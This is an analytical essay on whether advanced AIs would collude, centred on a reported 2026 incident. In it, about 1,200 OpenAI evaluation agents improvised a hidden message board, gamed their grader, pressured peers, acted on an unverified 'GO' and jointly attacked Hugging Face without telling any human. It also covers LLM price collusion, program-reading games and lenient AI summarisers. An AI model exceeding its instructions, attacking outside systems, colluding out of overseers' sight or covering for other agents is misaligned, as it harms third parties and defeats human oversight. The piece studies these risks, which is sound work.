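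Critics correctly answer that gradual growth can still end with AIs that act as a single agent, but Barnett's point is mainly about how much warning people would get. A better objection is that a smooth rise in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. In the model by Duclaux and colleagues, for example, cooperation became possible abruptly as transparency rose. A developer can also start a million copies of one model in a day, which is faster than any human organisation grows.

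If Barnett is right, people can begin to check the coordination argument now. If the argument is correct, models should get better at making and keeping agreements with one another as they improve, including agreements that their users would forbid. The check must also count failures to cooperate, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides into miscoordination, between agents with the same goal, and conflict, between agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted the agents to compete. The argument implies that as AIs improve, miscoordination and conflict will become rarer and collusion more common.

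Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that can lead to these failures. Several are familiar from bargaining theory, such as private information and unreliable promises. Another is emergent agency, their term for when a group of harmless systems has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a code called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of these tasks before. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves.

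On July 8 an agent that had decided its task was impossible found a place where other agents could see messages, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access to the records but did not pay them.)

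About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The incident therefore involved only copies and closely related models.

The agents divided up the work without anyone telling them to. One with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, then sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents specialised in searching for passwords, testing possible exploits or recruiting. The agents also invented rules for shared resources, under which an agent could own a file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to publish cryptographic keys,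 and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signature that it had apparently not checked.

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task for information that would help only the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured those that hesitated. One agent still had a very large budget but agreed because it believed its earlier cheating had already disqualified it. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment prepared a riskier version, but judged that this might ruin its own task and removed that version a few minutes before submitting its answer.

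The agents also often failed to coordinate. One announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored requests to pause or changed files they had been asked to leave alone.

The project also rested on a mistaken belief. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they thought the grader would reject it unless they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed days earlier. They had picked up the belief from a published description of the test and repeated it to one another on the board. Coordination let the 1,200 agents do more work, but they thought so much alike that none of them tested the belief by submitting the flag.

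### Why agents joined and what the others did

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting passwords or infrastructure that all could use | 66 |
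| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 per cent, the main motive seemed to be understanding the grader, and for about 30 per cent it was finding solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Loyalty to the group probably mattered more on the board as a whole than the last row suggests, because agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and few seemed to take from others without contributing.

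Agents commonly recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Many of the 500 or so agents that used the board but did not join the attack were not running at the time. Of the 533 that were active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90 per cent joined. A few refused because they considered it unethical. Agents that took part sometimes objected to a particular step. One that had played a leading role vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked system, and the agent that had suggested the email obeyed. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

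None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so. Some of these thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone, although they did not look for one.

This is discouraging for people who hope that AIs will keep one another in check, but it did not test AIs assigned to do so. OpenAI had not asked these agents to watch one another, and none had the role that Christiano's proposal relies on, an inspector rewarded for raising good objections. Ordinary safeguards also helped. When OpenAI later reran the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor that could exceed 100.

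OpenAI attributes the communication to training. It teaches its models to delegate work to other agents through an approved tool. In rare cases, agents that lacked the tool during training improvised their own channel, and the training reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. These findings give some direct support to the worry that AIs trained as teammates will keep working together in settings where people want them separate.

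The incident also bears on Barnett's prediction of early warning. An internal team at OpenAI had early warning when it noticed message-board activity in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On June 27, staff investigating an alert traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders who handled a further security incident in early July did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. Gradual growth gives people time to react only if someone recognises the early signs.

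### Why this says little about rivals

The agents had almost nothing to bargain over. A general method of fooling the grader would have helped all of them, and one agent's success took nothing from the others. They never faced the problem in premise 3, dividing a prize, and seldom faced the one in premise 4, relying on a promise that another agent would have gained by breaking.

In such a setting, a little goodwill can be enough for agents to cooperate. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing its own task and can give that up to raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. Together, the others would gain one extra pass on average, so the agent should agree if it cares about another agent's pass at least a twentieth as much as its own. A paperclip maximiser would place no value on a staple maximiser's success, so it would want payment for the sacrifice and some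 assurance that it would still be paid once it had nothing left to offer.

The copies' shared training probably helped too. They wrote in the same clipped style and had learned that messages from other agents are usually worth acting on. AIs from rival companies might have learned to treat such messages as attacks.

Some of the coordination also came from gullibility. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent stopped because it recognised that the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. Such obedience could draw a rival's AI into a group as easily as a copy of the same AI, but Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate because they can check one another's promises. More intelligent agents should be harder to manipulate, so this source of coordination might weaken as AIs improve,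 even if others grow stronger.

The incident is better evidence for the narrower claim that AIs might find one another and start to communicate. The agents could not read each other's code, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, but they still built a working organisation within a few days. Defenders of the coordination argument no longer have to rely on theory to support this claim.

### Prices, programs and written strategies

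Experiments can put AIs in competition with each other, which the July incident did not. In an early example, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that sellers run by GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. The competing sellers ran on the same model, which is now several generations old. As Hartline's objection to similar work suggests, high prices alone do not prove that two sellers have reached an understanding.

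In the prisoner's dilemma, program equilibrium depends on players being able to tell what another program will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests this ability on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated version of the game. Models were given a program's code and had to predict whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled nearly every name in the code, so it was evidently following the logic. Models made more mistakes about programs that act partly at random.

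Whether 88 per cent is enough depends on the stakes. If it meant that a player could be 88 per cent sure of its partner, that would be more than enough for the one-shot game described earlier, which required a player to be only one-third sure. It would not be enough for the version in which a betrayed player loses 20, which required 91 per cent. Current models are much stronger than o4-mini and might well reach 91 per cent. But the programs were short scripts, and a model that can read a script may be far from able to read another model's weights.

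The same researchers then had copies of Kimi-K2, an openly available Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, a copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The copies told to use deception attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, yet they did not score much better than their opponents. Even the copies told not to deceive or exploit anyone wrote many countermeasures.

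These copies had different instructions, so the experiment is closer to a case of rival AIs than the July incident was. But they were still one model in different roles, and each could probably guess how the other would write code. Success against deceivers of equal ability is also little evidence of what would happen if one side were much cleverer. The paper mentions an earlier, less hopeful study, in which agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation even though they were transparent to one another.

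*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces the programs with short written descriptions and gives only one of the two players a choice. That player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and then either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. Claude Opus 4.6 judged what the dictator's strategy implied in each game.

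The highest-scoring strategy shares only with players that would share with it. The strategy that always takes came last, because the only strategy that shared with it was the one that always shares. That strategy came second from last, because four of the nine strategies took everything from it.

The second-from-last place matters more for humans than the first. People who cannot tell which AIs would treat them well cannot cooperate only with those AIs, so they risk becoming the player that everyone can safely exploit. One of the nine strategies offers some hope because it treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. With a sum of 60 and the diminishing returns that Glass assumes, a dictator who takes everything from a defenceless player gains 0.68 units of utility. Losing the share from a player who uses this protective strategy lowers the dictator's utility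 by 3.43, about five times as much. A single protector can therefore leave a dictator worse off for exploiting as many as five defenceless players.

A friendly minority of AIs might protect humans without having to win a war, by refusing to deal with any AI that mistreated humans. This would work only if the minority had something the other AIs wanted and could not take by force.

The referee applied strategies it was given, so the tournament shows which rules do well among players that can read one another, but not which rules a model would adopt if it had something at stake. Having one model interpret both sides also removes a difficulty that AIs from different makers would face, since each would have to trust its own reading of the other.

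### Newcomb's problem and agents that think alike

Newcomb's problem is the standard test of the decision theories that might let AIs cooperate without communicating. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already inside. Under evidential decision theory, the player should take only the closed box, because people who do so almost always find the million. A player who accepts the evidential argument has a similar reason to cooperate with a copy of itself.

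In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and put them to models from several developers. The models' stated views differed considerably, and those that reasoned better about the problems tended to favour evidential decision theory. If that trend continued, it would support Ruthenis's argument that good reasoners converge on ways of thinking that let them cooperate. But the models' training data presumably included a great deal of philosophy arguing for taking one box or two, and a model's stated answer to Newcomb's problem may not predict what it would do if it could gain by betraying a partner.

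The July incident offers some behavioural evidence. Its agents were nearly all copies of one another, which is the most favourable case for coordination through similar reasoning. On July 9 one agent created a personal mailbox on the message board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first. Wijk and colleagues found that the practice spread after other agents saw examples and copied them.

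Similar minds did invent the same thing, a mailbox, much as Ruthenis would predict. But a mailbox is useful only if the sender knows to look for it, and the copies could not work that out separately without seeing it. Agents with identical tasks that wanted to work together also found each other through the board and exchanged notes.

### Whether models protect one another

A model that covers for another at its user's expense would be a poor inspector, whatever its reasons. The agents on the message board partly behaved this way. OpenAI wanted each agent to attempt its own task alone, but some abandoned their tasks to help the others. The agents also kept quiet about what the others were doing, although their loyalty was limited, since a few sabotaged data transfers.

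The investigation produced a second, more ambiguous case. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

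This leniency may not come from loyalty. A model that has read a million words of someone's reasoning might adopt that person's outlook, whoever they are. Researchers could test this by giving the same model comparable records of misconduct by a human, a copy of itself and a competitor's model. If it were equally lenient toward all three, the flaw would be in how it reads. If it were more lenient toward AIs in general, including those of other developers, that would be a bigger problem for anyone who plans to use AIs as inspectors.

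### Evidence to look for as systems improve

The strongest evidence for the coordination argument would be two AIs from different developers, with conflicting goals and something real to lose, reaching a forbidden agreement and keeping it. No experiment described here shows this. The evidence would be stronger still if either AI could have earned a larger reward by reporting the other to humans, because the agreement would have survived the temptation that Drexler's and Christiano's arguments rely on.

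A useful experiment would compare three kinds of pair on the same task: copies of one model, different models from one developer, and models from rival developers. If copies colluded in 80 per cent of trials and rivals in 10 per cent, that would suggest that today's collusion depends on a shared origin, and that a world with several developers might contain several blocs. If the rivals' figure rose towards 80 per cent in later generations, the case for a single coalition would be much stronger. The experiment should also vary whether both AIs can win the whole prize or must split it, because AIs that collude in the first case may stop in the second. Measuring how often they stop would provide the first real data on premise 3.

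It would be evidence against the argument if stronger models continued to inform on their rivals even when they could have made a deal, or if they kept failing to agree on terms, as bargaining theory allows. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If that training remained effective as the models became more capable, it would support Drexler's view that designers can prevent collusion.

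Failures to coordinate today are weaker evidence, because the argument depends on abilities that present systems lack, such as verifying what another mind will do. Good behaviour will also become harder to interpret. The July agents thought constantly about how the grader would judge them, and a model that suspects it is in an experiment on collusion may behave differently. Investigators could read those agents' plans in their messages because the agents rarely tried to hide from people. If researchers see less collusion in future models, they will have to work out whether the models have stopped colluding or have learned to hide it.
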